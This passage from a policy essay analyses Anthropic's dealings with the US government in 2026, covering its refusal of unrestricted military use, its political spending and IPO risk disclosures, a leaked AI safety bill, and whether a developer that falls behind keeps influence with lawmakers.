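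If Anthropic had given in, the military would have used Claude for any lawful purpose, with no filters that Anthropic controlled. OpenAI's arrangement is more restrictive than that, if it works as OpenAI describes. So the refusal may have led to a slightly safer result than agreeing would have, even though the military lost very little capability.

None of this shows that refusal would prevent a more dangerous use. Like safeguards against misuse, refusal fails if even one other supplier is willing, and the military found eight willing suppliers.

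Being at the frontier did help Anthropic afterward. Two months after the president wrote that the government would not do business with the company again, Amodei was discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials. The reason was Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding security flaws. Anthropic had briefed several agencies before releasing it to anyone outside the company, and news reports said that NASA and the NSA had begun to use it. (The California court had suspended the first set of measures in March, which made this easier.)

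A company whose best model was a year old would probably not have had that second chance. Leading made Anthropic too useful for the government to ignore, though it did not get the company the contract terms it wanted.

### What revenue buys in politics

A company with plenty of money can fight the government in two courts at once, give agencies free access to a new model, pay people to draft laws, and fund political groups. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor lighter rules.

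These sums are small for an AI company. Anthropic's $20 million was about 0.1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Cohere, which had raised about $1.6 billion before its merger, could have afforded it. So money for lobbying is one of the last things a developer would lose by falling behind.

Anthropic told investors that its political activity also carries risks. The company might face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Besides the Pentagon case, the company listed several open problems, including a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of export controls on its models, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with larger companies. It still expects to continue its advocacy.

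*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a less familiar risk from the same filing, in which Anthropic wrote that regulators had already used its disclosures as grounds for examining it more closely than "less transparent competitors". A careful developer is supposed to influence others partly by being open about danger. If that openness attracts punishment instead, competitors will learn to disclose less.

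### The draft bill of October 2026

On October 16, Politico published an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lansing, who was unimpressed, notes that the draft set the threshold at a risk of killing "more than 50 people".

Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). The bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a license, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

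The requirement to prove imminent danger seems like the most serious weakness. Anthropic's own tests left it in a "zone of ambiguity" about its models, and a government with less information could rarely prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would have allowed intervention mainly in cases so clear that the developer would probably have stopped already.

About six weeks later, Amodei published principles for legislation that left much more room for state laws. The criticism may have changed Anthropic's position, or Anthropic may have already held this view in October and thought that Congress would pass only something weaker. Either way, access let Anthropic put a draft in front of lawmakers but did not let it control how they and others received it.

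Lansing thinks Anthropic wants regulation only on its own terms, and cites its record in California, where it opposed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and endorsed the weaker SB 53 a year later. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, and once legislators had made many of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But Anthropic did help make the bill less strict, and a developer that sells frontier models will always have some interest in rules it can accept.

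### Whether lawmakers would listen to a follower

Lawmakers listen to some companies because they lead in AI, and to others for reasons that don't require having the best model. Germany's government listened to Aleph Alpha because it was a German company in an industry that Germany wanted to have. The Senate listened to IBM because it was a large, established supplier with long experience of AI.

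The White House Accord suggests where the line might be. Its six signatories included Meta and SpaceX's xAI, whose models were about half a year behind the leaders, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. Cohere and IBM did not sign. So a developer that falls six months behind but remains very large can probably still expect an invitation, while one that becomes a specialist supplier may not. (Nobody outside the White House knows exactly how it chose the companies.)

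A follower would also have less to tell officials. When Anthropic briefed them about Mythos, it described a danger that nobody else could yet demonstrate. A company without such a model can comment on the leaders' published results, but so can a university or METR, which have no product to sell.

Lawmakers may also trust a follower's motives less. A leader that asks for limits on frontier models is asking for limits on itself, as Anthropic pointed out to its investors. If a company asks for the same limits after losing the lead, its competitors will accuse it of trying to hold them back, and they will sometimes be right. It could answer the accusation by accepting the limits first, although it would be giving up less than the leader would.

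A developer that no longer leads could still be a very good witness on narrower questions, such as auditing and logging, because customers in regulated industries already pay it to keep careful records. A trusted niche probably helps most with catastrophic risk in this way, since the same records and auditors could later support a rule that covers all developers.

A company that expects to fall behind has good reason to seek legislation early. SB 53 will bind the largest frontier developers in California even if Anthropic is no longer among the leaders and has lost its influence with state lawmakers.
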